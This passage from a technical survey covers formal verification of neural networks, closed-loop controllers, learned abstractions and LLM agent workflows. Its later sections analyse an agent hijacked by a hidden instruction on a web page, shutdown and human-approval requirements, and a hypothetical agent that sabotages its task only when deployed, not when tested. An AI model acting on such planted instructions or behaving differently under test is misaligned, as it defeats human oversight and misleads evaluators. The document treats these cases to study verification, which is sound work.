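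The interval must therefore be multiplied by the number of neurons merged at the edge's source. If two neurons feed two others with weights 7, 10, 8 and 11, merging each pair gives an edge with the interval [14, 22]. This is sound because the merged neuron can take the average v̄ of the original values v₁, …, vₙ. The original sum w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ then equals w·v̄ for some w between n times the smallest weight and n times the largest. Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal state this for all real numbers, but their proof needs the values to be non-negative. With weights 1 and 0 and values 1 and −1, the sum is 1 and the average is 0, so no w works. ReLU outputs are never negative, so the construction is still sound.

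The resulting interval network can give many outputs for one input. If the input and output neurons stay unmerged, these outputs always include the original network's output, so a bound on the interval network's outputs also holds for the original network.

The experiments used a network from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, with six hidden layers of 50 neurons. The optimisation solver Gurobi never finished on the full network, but it could compute ranges for networks with 2 to 32 abstract nodes. The ranges narrowed as the number of nodes grew, but they also depended heavily on which neurons were merged. With two abstract nodes, the upper bound varied by a factor of two across 30 random mergings.

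### Which neurons may be merged

Verifying an interval network requires a solver that supports intervals. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019) instead constructs a smaller, ordinary network N̄ that any existing verifier can check, with N̄(x) ≥ N(x) for every input x. If N̄ never exceeds c, neither does N.

Merging arbitrary neurons would break this inequality. The network R(2x) − R(x) outputs x for positive x. If its two neurons are merged by taking the larger incoming weight and adding the outgoing ones, the result is (1 − 1)·R(2x) = 0, which is too low. Elboher and colleagues therefore first split each hidden neuron into at most four copies, without changing the network's output, so that each copy has two clear attributes:

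- its outgoing weights are all positive or all negative;
- raising its value either always raises the network's output or always lowers it.

Two neurons may be merged if they are in the same layer and share both attributes. The merged neuron's outgoing weights are the sums of the original weights. Its incoming weights are the larger of the original weights if increasing the neuron's value increases the output, and the smaller ones otherwise.

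In one of their examples, two neurons that raise the output give

N(x₁, x₂) = 8·R(4x₁ − x₂) + 4·R(2x₁ − 3x₂),

where x₁ and x₂ come from earlier ReLU neurons. The rule merges them into N̄(x₁, x₂) = 12·R(4x₁ − x₂). If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, N is at most 40 and N̄ is at most 48. The merged network therefore proves that N never exceeds 50. It fails to prove that N never exceeds 45, and returns the spurious counterexample (1, 0), where N is only 40.

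The argument requires non-negative inputs, since a larger weight on a negative input makes the sum smaller. ReLU guarantees such inputs for layers after the first hidden layer, but the network's inputs may have to be shifted to make them non-negative.

After a spurious counterexample, the tool splits off the neuron whose weights and value the merge distorted most, then runs the verifier again. Each split brings N̄ closer to N, and after finitely many splits the two are equal, so the loop terminates if the underlying verifier does. Elboher and colleagues combined this loop with the verifier Marabou and ran it on all 45 ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of 20 hours per query.

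| | Marabou alone | With abstraction |
|---|---|---|
| 90 queries on expert-written properties: solved | 35 | 58 |
| median time where both succeeded | 63,671 s | 1,045 s |
| 900 queries on small input changes: solved | 893 | 805 |
| median time where both succeeded | 15.07 s | 0.026 s |

Abstraction was much faster on typical queries, but it solved 88 fewer queries in the second set. The final networks for the expert-written properties averaged 385 nodes, more than the original 310, because the preliminary splitting can quadruple the number of hidden neurons.

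Later work kept the over-approximating principle. *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning* (2022) builds on the same merging and splitting. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) merges neurons whose values have similar bounds on the given input region and represents them by an interval that contains all their values. *DeepAbstract* (2020) instead merges neurons that behave almost alike on a data set, but this similarity does not by itself limit how much they differ on other inputs.

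### Bisimulation between networks

Merging neurons can also be exact. Prabhakar (2021), in *Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction*, calls a partition of the neurons a bisimulation if any two neurons in the same class have the same activation function, the same bias and, for every class of the previous layer, the same total incoming weight from that class. For example, one neuron with incoming weights 1 and 3 and another with 2 and 2 can be merged if the two source neurons are in the same class. Larsen and Skou's bisimulation for Markov chains also compares totals for each class, but it sums the probabilities of outgoing steps.

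If the input and output neurons stay separate, the merged network computes exactly the same function. The proof shows layer by layer that neurons in one class always have equal values, so only the total weight from the class matters. Partition refinement finds the smallest such network in polynomial time.

Sums of trained weights are rarely exactly equal, so Prabhakar also allows the sums and biases to differ by up to δ. The resulting output error is bounded, but the bound grows exponentially with depth. For ReLU, it is multiplied from one layer to the next by 2a, where a is the size of the largest layer times the largest absolute weight. With 50 neurons per layer, weights up to 0.5 and seven layers of weights, the final bound exceeds ten billion times δ. The actual error may be far smaller, but this bound cannot establish that. Prabhakar reports no experiments.

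All these results support claims about one evaluation of the network, such as "for every input in this region, the output is at most c". They don't cover what happens after the output moves the car and the network receives a new input. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini point out in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) that a policy can be robust at every step and still become unsafe as errors build up over many steps. Verifying a temporal property therefore requires a model of the whole loop.

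### From output bounds to a transition system

Suppose the equations of motion are known, so that the next state depends only on the present state and the network's output. A finite model of the loop can then be built as follows:

1. Cut the state space into cells whose members all have the same labels. Everything outside the grid forms one more cell, which counts as unsafe and has steps to every cell.
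2. For each cell inside the grid, bound the network's outputs over all states in the cell.
3. Use these bounds and the equations of motion to compute a region that contains every possible next state.
4. Add a step to every cell that this region touches.
5. Repeat from the initial cells until no new cell appears.

Pairing each state with its cell gives a simulation because the region in step 3 contains the true next state. Any universal formula that holds in the model therefore also holds in the loop. Without the extra cell, the model would omit steps that leave the grid.

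The precision depends on the output bounds. Let a car at distance y from a wall move by

u = R(y) − R(1.5y − 1)

at each step. Between 1 and 3 m this equals 1 − y/2, so the next distance is 1 + y/2, and the car approaches the 2 m mark without crossing it. Take the cells "near", from 1 m up to but not including 2 m, and "far", from 2 m up to but not including 3 m. In reality, a near car stays near and a far car stays far.

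Bounding each neuron separately on the near cell puts R(y) between 1 and 2 and R(1.5y − 1) between 0.5 and 2. This gives u a range of −1 to 1.5, wider than its true range of 0 to 0.5, because the bounds ignore that both neurons depend on the same y.

| How the model bounds a step | Steps from near | Steps from far |
|---|---|---|
| exactly | near | far |
| exact range of u, added to the range of y | near, far | near, far |
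| each neuron separately | under 1 m, near, far, 3 m or more | under 1 m, near, far, 3 m or more |

With the loosest bounds, the model contains a collision that cannot happen. Exact ranges for u are enough to prove that the car always stays at least 1 m from the wall, although the model still contains two steps that the car cannot take, because y and u were bounded independently. With six smaller cells, each a third of a metre wide, even the loosest bounds prove that the car stays between 1 and 3 m from the wall.

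### A robot that steers by laser

*Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems* (Sun, Khedr and Shoukry, 2018) applies this scheme to a robot that moves among obstacles in the plane. A LiDAR scanner measures the distance to the nearest obstacle along many laser beams, and a ReLU network turns the readings into a control input. The robot's dynamics are linear, and the scanner keeps a fixed heading.

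The sensor readings jump when a beam moves past the corner of an obstacle, so Sun and colleagues divide the plane into regions in which each beam always hits the same edge. Within a region, the readings are an affine function of position (linear plus a constant). A small grid covers the remaining state variables.

They build the model by starting with a step between every two cells and deleting those that a solver proves impossible. If a check doesn't finish, the step stays, which makes the model less precise but keeps it sound. The solver guesses which ReLU neurons are active. Once these are fixed, the network is affine too, and the remaining problem is convex. With 32 neurons there are about 4.3 billion combinations of active and inactive neurons, but only 11 could occur in the region they tested. Finding the impossible combinations in advance cut the time for checking steps by two to three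 orders of magnitude.

Finally, the algorithm works backwards from the cells that touch an obstacle. Every cell that cannot reach any of them is safe to start from. As usual for sampled systems, the guarantee covers only the sampling instants.

With 298 beams and obstacles with 12 corners, Sun and colleagues partitioned the plane into 142,487 regions in 87 seconds. The network was the bottleneck, and its depth mattered more than its size. Preparing a single region took about three and a half hours both for a network with 182 neurons in two layers and for one with 62 neurons in three. For a network with two layers of 40 neurons, it took between 54 and 216 seconds. Even at 54 seconds per region, preparing all the regions one after another would take about 90 days, though smaller regions should be faster. They timed the stages separately and did not report a complete run.

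*Case Study* (2019) tried closed-loop verification on a racing car that drives through hallways using LiDAR. It varied the size of the network, the number of beams and the training algorithm across a dozen setups. Verisig was the only existing tool that could represent the LiDAR model.

### Probabilities of failure

If the environment also involves chance, the cells form an MDP. In *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Bacci and Parker compute an upper bound on the probability that a learned policy fails within k steps. Their cells are boxes, and they use interval arithmetic to find the possible next boxes, so the environment's equations must be suitable for it. The construction starts from the initial boxes and stops at depth k or at a box that contains a failure.

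In the two-cell car example, a spurious step makes the probability bound much looser. Suppose that at each step, with probability 0.01, a fault makes the car slide 1 m towards the wall whatever the network outputs. A car that starts far away comes closer than 1 m only after two such faults, and the probability of at least two in ten steps is 0.43%. In the model with exact ranges for u, the scheduler can move the car from far to near at the first step without a fault. One fault in the remaining nine steps is then enough, so the bound rises to 8.6%, which is sound but twenty times too high.

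*Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extended the work to policies that choose actions at random with probabilities given by the network. These probabilities vary within a cell, so the model sets lower and upper bounds on them, as an interval MDP does. The earlier method described sets of states more coarsely and used a more basic form of refinement.

### Training on the cells

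Output bounds are needed only because the network can react differently to different states in the same cell. Trainify, a 2022 framework, removes this need by training the policy on the cells themselves. The network receives a description of the cell instead of the exact state, so it chooses the same action everywhere in the cell. Evaluating the network once per cell gives that action exactly, and only the car's motion still has to be bounded.

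The checker can therefore treat the network as a black box, whatever its size or activation function. *Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024), which describes a competing method that analyses the network itself, acknowledges that this should make Trainify's verification more efficient, but reports that its own method needed far fewer training steps on most tasks.

The grid makes the policy coarser, since the car cannot steer differently at two points in the same cell. The guarantee covers only the network combined with the grid, so the proof no longer applies if an engineer later feeds the exact state into the network.

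### Sizes, properties and liveness in 2026

Most tools in the July 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues check single decisions of a policy. Only three tools in their table check several steps, and two of these give only probabilistic guarantees. The survey's benchmarks test whether sensor noise can change the action that a fully connected ReLU network outputs in tasks such as aircraft collision avoidance, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a simulated spacecraft. On these tasks, tools that propagate approximate bounds through the network scale better than exact solvers. Closed-loop checking has no standard benchmarks.

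For LTL formulas, a checker combines the model of the loop with an automaton for the formula. Marzari and colleagues call this intractable when the state has many dimensions or the horizon is long. Networks with memory add a further problem because their behaviour also depends on a hidden state. An over-approximation of the hidden states usually includes some that no history of observations could produce, which leads to spurious counterexamples. Transformers are harder still because their attention mechanism is not piecewise linear, and the survey lists them among the open problems.

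Its table has columns for robustness and safety but none for liveness, although the text lists task completion as a goal of verification. As with the worker's jobs, a finite model can prove completion only if the time to reach the goal is bounded. The car comes within 0.1 m of the 2 m mark after at most four steps. A model with cells 0.1 m wide and each neuron bounded separately cannot prove this, because the cell from 2.1 to 2.2 m has a step to itself and the model's car can stay there forever. With cells 0.02 m wide, every step from outside the goal leads to a cell closer to it, so no such loop remains. Proving that the car arrives takes 100 cells, compared with 6 for proving that it keeps its distance from the wall.

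A certificate can replace the grid. It is a function V of the state that falls by at least a fixed amount at every step until the system reaches its goal, like the ranks used to recover liveness for programs. For the car, V = |y − 2| works. While V is above 0.1 it falls by at least 0.05 per step, so a car that starts with V at most 1 reaches the goal within 18 steps. Until then V stays at most 1, which also keeps the car at least 1 m from the wall. The condition on V concerns a single step, and |y − 2| = R(y − 2) + R(2 − y) is a small ReLU network, so the temporal claim becomes a bound on a network's output, which existing verifiers can check.

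*Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024) trains such a certificate together with the controller. Marabou searches for states that violate the conditions, and training resumes with added data points near each violation until Marabou finds none. This loop may never end, but if it does, the proof covers every state in the region, not just the sampled ones. Marzari and colleagues caution that a certificate only shifts the burden of verification, because it is another network to verify. Like the finite models, most certificates assume that the equations of motion are known or accurately approximated.

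## Abstractions learned from data, 2019–2026

A trained certificate becomes a proof once a solver has checked it in every state. Abstract models can be learned in the same way. A learning algorithm proposes a model from sampled states and steps, and a separate check establishes that the required relation holds between the model and the system. The transfer theorems need this relation to hold in every reachable state, so agreement on the samples is not enough.

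How strongly people can check the relation depends on what they know about the system. If they have its program text or equations, a solver can prove the relation, and the theorems apply unchanged. If they have only a simulator or a log, they can show at best that the relation holds with high probability.

### Models that a solver has checked

Researchers learn models to reduce the computation needed to build and use abstractions. Abate (2025) writes in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* that existing algorithms either take a long time to build a small abstraction or quickly build a large one that is computationally demanding to use.

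In *Neural Abstractions* (2022), Alessandro Abate, Alec Edwards and Mirco Giacobbe replace complicated equations of motion dx/dt = f(x) with a ReLU network N. They train N on samples of f in the same kind of loop used to train certificates, in which a solver searches the region of interest for states where f and N differ by more than ε. Once no such state exists, every run of the original system within the region is also a run of dx/dt = N(x) + d, where the disturbance d may take any value of size up to ε. The new system therefore over-approximates the original there, so if the new system is safe, the original is too.

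The new system is also easier to analyse, because a ReLU network is affine on each of finitely many pieces. On the interval from 0 to 1, for example, 0.5·R(x) + R(x − 0.5) has two affine pieces and stays within 1/16 of x². Four pieces reduce the error to 1/64, but every piece becomes a mode that the verification tool has to track. The method performed about as well as a mature tool for nonlinear systems and also worked on systems where f has infinite slope at some point, as √x does at 0.

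*Bisimulation Learning* (Abate, Giacobbe and Schnitzer, 2024) learns a finite stutter bisimulation, which preserves LTL without X in both directions, for deterministic systems, where each state has one successor. The candidate is a decision tree with linear conditions on the variables, and its leaves are the classes of states. Each class R has one successor class Q and a linear ranking function with natural-number values. If Q differs from R, every state in R must step either into Q or to a state of R with a lower rank. Ranks cannot fall forever, so no run stays in R forever. If Q is R, every state in R must step to a state in R.

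The search for such a tree is a loop between a learner and a checker:

1. The learner looks for a tree and ranking functions that meet the conditions on all sampled steps.
2. If no tree of the current depth fits, the tree gets another layer.
3. The checker asks a solver for any state, sampled or not, that violates the conditions.
4. If the solver finds one, it joins the samples and the loop starts again. Otherwise the classes form a stutter bisimulation.

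One example program takes two integers x and y and subtracts the smaller from the larger until they are equal. The only label records whether the program has ended, so the learning procedure starts with two classes, x = y and x ≠ y. Counterexamples then lead it to split the unequal pairs by whether both numbers are positive. If they are, x + y falls at every step and can serve as a ranking function. All other unequal pairs run forever. The final model has three classes, which show exactly which inputs make the program stop.

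If at least one input makes a program run for ever, the termination tools Ultimate and CPAChecker return only a negative answer. On synchronisation protocols, Abate and colleagues' method was faster than the model checker nuXmv when the system stuttered for long periods. However, the loop that learns the abstraction may never end, because a system may have no finite stutter bisimulation, or none that linear conditions can describe.

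*Branching Bisimulation Learning* extends the method to systems with choices and to all of CTL* without X. It uses a proof rule that Namjoshi had devised for proofs by hand. The rank r now belongs to a pair of states. Whenever s and t are in the same class and s → s′, one of the following must hold:

- t has a step to some state in the class of s′;
- s′ is still in the class of s, and r(s′, s′) < r(s, s);
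- t has a step to some t′ in its own class, and r(s′, t′) < r(s′, t).

So t can match the step immediately, ignore it (because s can stutter like this only finitely often), or move closer to a state that can match it. The solver checks whether t has such a step by trying each successor in turn, which requires a fixed limit on the number of successors.

The worker breaks that limit, because idle has infinitely many successors. A variant that counts up to the job length has at most two successors per state: idle(n) steps to idle(n+1) or to busy(n), and done steps to idle(1). The classes given by the labels then meet the conditions, with r(s, t) equal to n if t is busy(n) and 0 otherwise. The four-state quotient has a loop on idle, because the count can increase forever, and no loop on busy. It therefore proves P1, P2 and P4. Existential abstraction failed on P2, and no finite model with ordinary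 may and must steps could prove P4. The rank is the same n as in the proofs by hand, but an algorithm can search for it.

In experiments, the method performed about as well as mature tools on termination and LTL, and better on CTL and CTL* for systems with very large or infinite state spaces.

All of this depends on step 3. Abate notes that the solver's queries use full knowledge of the model. Without equations or program text, the solver has no formula to check.

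### A step that nobody has seen

Suppose engineers have only a log of a system's behavior. They divide the state space into cells and draw a step from one cell to another only if the log contains it. If a cell has 200 logged visits and none led to a crash, the model has no step from that cell to "crashed". If the system can crash from there, the model is missing a step and does not simulate the system, so AG ¬crashed can be true of the model and false of the system.

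What the log does support is a bound. If a crash has probability p on each visit, 200 visits without one have probability (1 − p)²⁰⁰. This is below 5% once p exceeds

1 − 0.05^(1/200) ≈ 1.5%.

At 95% confidence, the model must therefore include crash probabilities up to 1.5%, even though the log contains no crashes. At that upper limit, the chance of at least one crash in the next 100 visits is 1 − √0.05, or about 78%.

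Badings, Gracia and colleagues (2026), in *DARSY*, describe a tool that turns such counts into an interval MDP. It needs a simulator that can restart in a chosen state, and a Lipschitz constant L: under the same input and the same noise, two states at distance d must have successors at most L·d apart. For each cell and action, the tool

1. samples many steps;
2. draws a ball around each observed successor, with radius L times the largest distance from the sampled state to any point of its cell;
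3. counts, for each target cell, the balls that lie entirely inside it and the balls that touch it;
4. computes a lower bound on the step's probability from the first count and an upper bound from the second, using the Clopper–Pearson formula, which generalises the calculation above.

The ball contains the successor that any other state in the cell would have had under the same noise, so the bounds hold for the whole cell, not only the sampled points. If the engineers' value of L is too small, the bounds can be wrong no matter how much data they collect.

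### What "with confidence 1−β" adds

Each interval can be wrong, and the transfer theorem requires all of them to be correct. The tools therefore divide the permitted error probability β among all the bounds in the model, so that the chances of error add up to at most β.

Sharing β among all the bounds raises the upper bound on the probability of a step that was never observed. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues, 2026) models a pendulum with 200 × 200 cells and three actions, which requires about 97 million bounds. With β = 0.05 shared among them, the upper bound for a value never seen in 200 visits is 10%, compared with 1.5% if β were not shared. It falls to 2.1% after 1,000 visits and 0.09% after 25,000.

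Under the theorem, the model simulates the system with probability at least 1 − β over the draw of the data. When it does, any policy found on the model satisfies the specification on the system with probability at least λ over the system's runs, where λ is the value computed by robust value iteration. The chance that a data set gives λ ≥ 0.99 and the system's run then violates the specification is therefore at most β + 0.01. If the model does not simulate the system, the theorem gives no lower bound on the probability that the policy satisfies the specification.

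Because the guarantee covers all schedulers of the model at once, engineers can use the same data to search for the best policy. The stated confidence no longer holds if they discard data sets that give a disappointing λ and draw new ones until the result looks good. With β = 0.05 and twenty data sets, the chance that at least one of the models is wrong can be as high as 64%. The guarantee also assumes that noise in later operation follows the same distribution as in the data.

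For some specifications, no amount of data gives a useful guarantee. Every transition not seen in the data keeps a positive upper bound on its probability, so nature, the opponent that picks probabilities within the intervals, can send a little probability to the unsafe cells at every step. Over an infinite run, failure becomes certain. Nazeri and colleagues prove that the guaranteed probability of "always safe" is then 0 for every controller, even if the real system is almost certain to remain safe, and they give a quick test for specifications with this defect. A deadline avoids the problem, and so does a known limit on how far the noise can push the system, because the model can soundly leave out transitions beyond that limit.

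DARSY accepts only specifications that a finite run can confirm, such as reaching a goal without a collision or staying safe for a fixed number of steps. It uses a small first batch of samples to select the cells the system is likely to reach. It then uses an independent second batch to bound the probability of landing anywhere else, and counts that whole probability as failure. This avoids a separate upper bound for each of thousands of unseen cells.

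The guarantees, at 99.9% confidence, depend heavily on the number of samples per cell and action:

| Task | 1,000 samples | 10,000 samples | 100,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| weak car climbs a hill | 0.055 | 0.770 | 0.974 |
| car steers to a goal past obstacles | 0.356 | 0.918 | 0.991 |
| pendulum with Gaussian noise swings up | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.622 |

The policy for the hill succeeded in all 1,000 simulated runs, even where its guaranteed probability of success was only 5.5%. The guarantee was low because 1,000 samples give little information about a task that takes many steps. Adding bounds on the probability of entering whole blocks of cells raised the guarantee for the pendulum from 0.622 to 0.743.

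Nazeri and colleagues reduce the number of bounds by estimating each coordinate of the next state separately. This let them model a robot with two position and two velocity coordinates, for which the ordinary method ran out of memory. They guaranteed success with probability 0.868 from 25,000 samples per cell and action, or about 182 billion samples for 810,000 cells and nine actions. A real robot taking one step per second would need nearly 6,000 years to produce that many, so the samples must come from a simulator, and the guarantee then applies to the simulator.

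Estimating the coordinates separately also requires the noise to be independent across coordinates. Nazeri and colleagues prove that if the joint probabilities of the cells are not products of the per-coordinate probabilities, no model of this form is sound, however wide its intervals.

### Compressing the state

Grids become impractically large when the state includes many sensor readings. Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2025), in *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space*, consider a robot whose state consists of its position in the plane and 24 range readings. A grid with ten intervals for each of these 26 numbers would have 10²⁶ cells. They instead train an encoder network that compresses the state to two numbers, and they divide this two-dimensional latent space into cells.

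Different states can have the same code, so a code may have many possible next codes even though the robot is deterministic, and the abstraction must include them all. Reed and colleagues learn a set-valued prediction, enlarge the predicted set by an error bound, and add a transition to every cell it touches. They also enlarge the image of each obstacle, and count a code as "goal" only if no reachable state outside the goal has it. The resulting relation pairs each state with the cell that contains its code. If every path of the abstraction from a cell reaches the goal safely, so does the robot from every state whose code is in that cell.

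The stated confidence is 1 − δ, where δ is 10⁻⁵ in the experiments. But δ covers only the sampling that locates the obstacles and the goal in the latent space. The steps rely on a regression, and the error bound for this regression holds only if the dynamics are smooth in a particular sense and there are enough data to learn an accurate representation of them. The confidence level does not include the chance that these assumptions are false.

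For the robot, the method verified about 48% of the latent space. A smaller example, a system with three variables, spirals in towards the origin. A model learned on a grid in the original space was not enough to prove that the system arrives, because uncertainty about the slow variables gave cells spurious self-loops, the same defect as the loop on busy. These loops disappeared in the two-dimensional latent space, which mixes slow and fast variables, and the proof covered almost the whole space.

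### Bounds that hold on average

Reinforcement learning uses latent models too, mostly to make training easier. In 2019, Carles Gelada and colleagues introduced DeepMDP, which trains an encoder together with an MDP on its codes. Training minimises the error in the predicted reward and the Kantorovich distance between the predicted and actual distributions over next codes. If both are small in every state, the model's values are close to the true ones everywhere, much as in the theorem of Ferns and colleagues.

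Training cannot measure errors in every state, only their averages L_R and L_P over the states that the policy visits. The corresponding bound is

average |Q(s, a) − Q̄(s, a)| ≤ (L_R + γ·K·L_P) / (1 − γ),

where Q and Q̄ are the values of taking action a in state s according to the environment and the model, and K limits how steeply the model's values can change. The average on the left is over visited states as well. Suppose it is at most 0.05, with γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, so that no value exceeds 10. In a state that accounts for one visit in 100,000, the model can be wrong by the full 10, because this adds only 0.0001 to the average. Rare states are often the dangerous ones.

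In 2022, Florent Delgrange, Ann Nowé and Guillermo Pérez made the latent states discrete so that a model checker can analyse them, and proved similar bounds for reaching a goal and for reaching it safely. They estimate L_R and L_P from samples with a stated confidence. Their 2023 version, based on optimal transport, trained up to ten times faster and generally gave better models. In both versions, the confidence applies only to the accuracy of the estimated averages under the policy that produced the samples. It does not guarantee that the model simulates the environment, and a new policy optimised on the model may reach states where the model is wrong.

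Statistical models of perception have the same weakness. In a 2023 case study of an aircraft that taxis by camera, Păsăreanu and colleagues replaced the camera and its network with a table of how often the network mistakes one position for another on a set of images, so that a probabilistic model checker could analyse the whole control loop. Suppose the table gives an error rate of 10%, and the system fails after three errors in a row. If errors are independent, the probability that the network gets three given images wrong is 0.1%. If glare causes all the errors and lasts for the whole run, the probability is 10%. A sound model would need a bound on the error rate that holds in every condition, including glare.

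### Language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model and uses its output to choose the next tool. Nobody has equations for such a system, and two runs from the same prompt can differ.

ProbGuard is a run-time monitor for agents. It describes each moment of a run by the truth values of a few predicates, such as "the stove is on" and "someone is in the kitchen", and estimates a Markov chain over these combinations from recorded runs. During a run, it computes the probability of reaching an unsafe combination and intervenes when that probability exceeds a threshold.

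This chain does not over-approximate the agent. It gives each combination of predicates a single distribution over next steps, averaged over all recorded situations with those predicates. Suppose 1% of recorded runs involve a web page with a hidden malicious instruction, and the agent takes an unsafe step in half of those runs and in no others. If no predicate records the instruction's presence, the chain gives the unsafe step a probability of 0.5%, but an agent that has read such a page takes it with probability 50%, and an attacker can make sure the agent reads one. More recorded runs would only make the 0.5% estimate more precise. An interval from 0 to 50% would be sound for these two situations, but it would constantly trigger a warning at any reasonable threshold. The chain is still useful as an early warning system, which can help without a proof of soundness.

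AgentProof starts from the agent's program, which many developers write as a workflow graph. The nodes are model calls, tools and human approvals, and the edges are the permitted next steps. AgentProof combines the graph with finite automata that express requirements and searches for a path that violates one. The graph can be a true over-approximation of the order in which nodes run. If the language model chooses among three outgoing edges, the graph contains all three, whatever the model's probabilities. When every path to the payment node passes through human approval, so does every run that reaches payment, provided that the framework prevents any step missing from the graph.

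The labels are the weak point, because every node where a payment can happen must be labeled "payment". If an earlier node gives the language model a command shell, the agent may be able to pay from there without entering the payment node. The graph is sound only if that earlier node is labeled with everything the shell can do, in which case the check reports that a payment can precede approval.

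## AI safety requirements and whether they survive abstraction

A workflow graph can be used to prove that approval comes before payment because the requirement concerns every run, so extra runs in the graph only make the check stricter. Other requirements on AI systems have different logical forms, and a requirement's form determines how closely the model must match the system. In the table, "stop" is true when an operator asks the system to halt, and "halted" is true once it has halted.

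| Requirement | Formula | Class | Relation that carries it from model to system |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment before approval | A(¬payment W approval) | universal, safety | simulation |
| Every stop request leads to a halt | AG(stop → AF halted) | universal, liveness | simulation, usually with a rank or fairness to exclude spurious loops |
| A halt follows within two steps | AG(stop → AX(halted ∨ AX halted)) | universal, safety, counts steps | simulation, but no stuttering relation |
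| Shutdown always remains possible | AG EF halted | mixes A and E | bisimulation, stutter bisimulation or must steps |
| The operator can always force a shutdown | AG ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F halted | game | one relation that is both a simulation and an alternating simulation |
| Harm has probability below p | P<p(F harm) | bound for every scheduler | probabilistic simulation or sound intervals |
| Same task, same output, whether tested or deployed | ∀π ∀π′ (task_π = task_π′ → G(out_π = out_π′)) | hyperproperty, all pairs of runs | trace inclusion, so also simulation |
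| Every deployed run has a matching test run | ∀π ∃π′ (deployed_π → tested_π′ ∧ task_π = task_π′ ∧ G(out_π = out_π′)) | hyperproperty, mixes ∀ and ∃ | equal sets of traces, so also bisimulation |

In alternating-time temporal logic, ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F halted means that the operator can choose moves that lead to a halt, whatever everyone else does.

The first row is quick to check, and the check finds real faults. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026), a survey of agent verification, reports that AgentProof handles graphs of up to 5,000 nodes in under a second. Of the 18 workflows AgentProof examined, 55% violated a policy that requires a human gate.

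The second and third rows are two readings of "it stops when told to". A finite log can show a violation of only the third, but the third can hold in a stuttering quotient even when it fails in the original system.

### Requirements that compare runs

A single run can't show whether a system meets the requirement to give the same output in tests and in deployment. Such a requirement is a hyperproperty, a term from *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009). A trace property is a set of traces, and a hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces. A system satisfies a hyperproperty when the system's set of traces is a member of it. Every trace property P corresponds to a hyperproperty, the set of all subsets of P.

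*Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2014) introduced HyperLTL, a logic for writing hyperproperties as formulas. It puts quantifiers over traces in front of an LTL formula and marks each label with the trace it belongs to, as in the last two rows of the table. The formula for "same task, same output" has the shape of observational determinism, an older security policy under which a system must look deterministic to anyone who sees only its public inputs and outputs. Here the secret is whether the system is in a test, and an agent that satisfies the formula reveals nothing about that secret through its outputs.

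**Theorem.** If every trace of M is a trace of A, and A satisfies a formula ∀π₁ … ∀πₖ ψ, where ψ has no quantifiers, then M satisfies the formula too.

The theorem holds because any k traces of M are also traces of A, and so together satisfy ψ. It applies to every ψ, including those that contain "eventually". Since simulation implies trace inclusion, the theorem also covers every over-approximating model that keeps the labels in ψ.

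Clarkson and Schneider characterise the requirements that transfer from an over-approximating model to the system as the subset-closed ones, meaning that a set of runs that satisfies one still does after some runs are removed. All safety hyperproperties are subset-closed, and their violations consist of finitely many finite runs. For example, an agent that must never reveal all k parts of a key might reveal one part in each of k runs, although no single run violates the requirement. A bound on the mean response time over all runs is not subset-closed, because removing the quick runs raises the mean, so a model with extra quick runs can satisfy the bound when the system does not.

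### How refinement can destroy secrecy

Requirements of the form "for every run there is another" do not transfer from an over-approximating abstraction to the system it abstracts. Clarkson and Schneider's example is a system that freely chooses whether to output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit h. Its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the value of h. A second system always outputs h. All its runs are also runs of the first system, but it always reveals the secret. Security researchers already knew this effect well when Clarkson and Schneider wrote.

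Let h = 1 mean that an agent is deployed and h = 0 that it is being tested, and let the output 1 mean that it sabotages its task. The model satisfies the requirement because it allows the agent to sabotage or not in either setting, so every deployed run has a matching test run. The real agent sabotages exactly when deployed, so it violates the requirement even though the model simulates it.

The truth of a HyperLTL formula depends only on the set of traces, so two systems with the same set of traces satisfy the same formulas. *Putting Strong Linearizability in Context* (2019) defines *strong observational refinement* for concurrent programs. It requires that for each scheduler of the implementation, some scheduler of the specification produces the same set of observable runs. A hyperproperty that holds of the specification under every scheduler then holds of the implementation under every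 scheduler.

Over-approximation can still disprove a requirement that every run has a matching partner run. Finkbeiner, Frenkel and colleagues (2023), in *Automata-Based Software Model Checking of Hyperproperties*, compute a set that contains every run with a partner and perhaps some runs without one. If the program has a run outside this set, that run has no partner and the requirement fails. A proof needs an under-approximation of the possible partners, because each partner must be a run that the system can really take. Such a run can be built from must steps.

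Even when a requirement of this form holds, it may guarantee little. If an agent sabotages half of its deployed runs and one test run in a million, every deployed run still has a matching test run, provided the sabotaged runs look the same in both settings. Clarkson and colleagues give a related example of a program that outputs 0, 1 or the secret. The program might be acceptable if its choices make each output value equally likely, but an adversary who can influence the choices could use it to leak information. People probably want a requirement that compares probabilities in testing and deployment, which HyperLTL cannot express.

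The quantifiers also affect how much memory it takes to check a finite system. According to Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, the memory needed for formulas with only universal quantifiers grows with the logarithm of the system's size. One change from ∀ to ∃ makes this growth polynomial, and each further change between ∀ and ∃ adds another exponential.

### Why models can seldom prove that two runs agree

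If the model satisfies "same task, same output", the theorem guarantees that the system does too. But an over-approximating model usually allows several outputs from each abstract state, so two of its runs can produce different outputs for the same task.

Suppose two copies of the worker without stops get jobs of the same length, one in a test and one in deployment. The requirement is that they finish at the same step, and they do, because the countdown doesn't depend on the setting. But if the abstraction drops n separately in each copy, one copy can leave the busy state while the other stays in it, so the abstract model violates the requirement even though the worker satisfies it.

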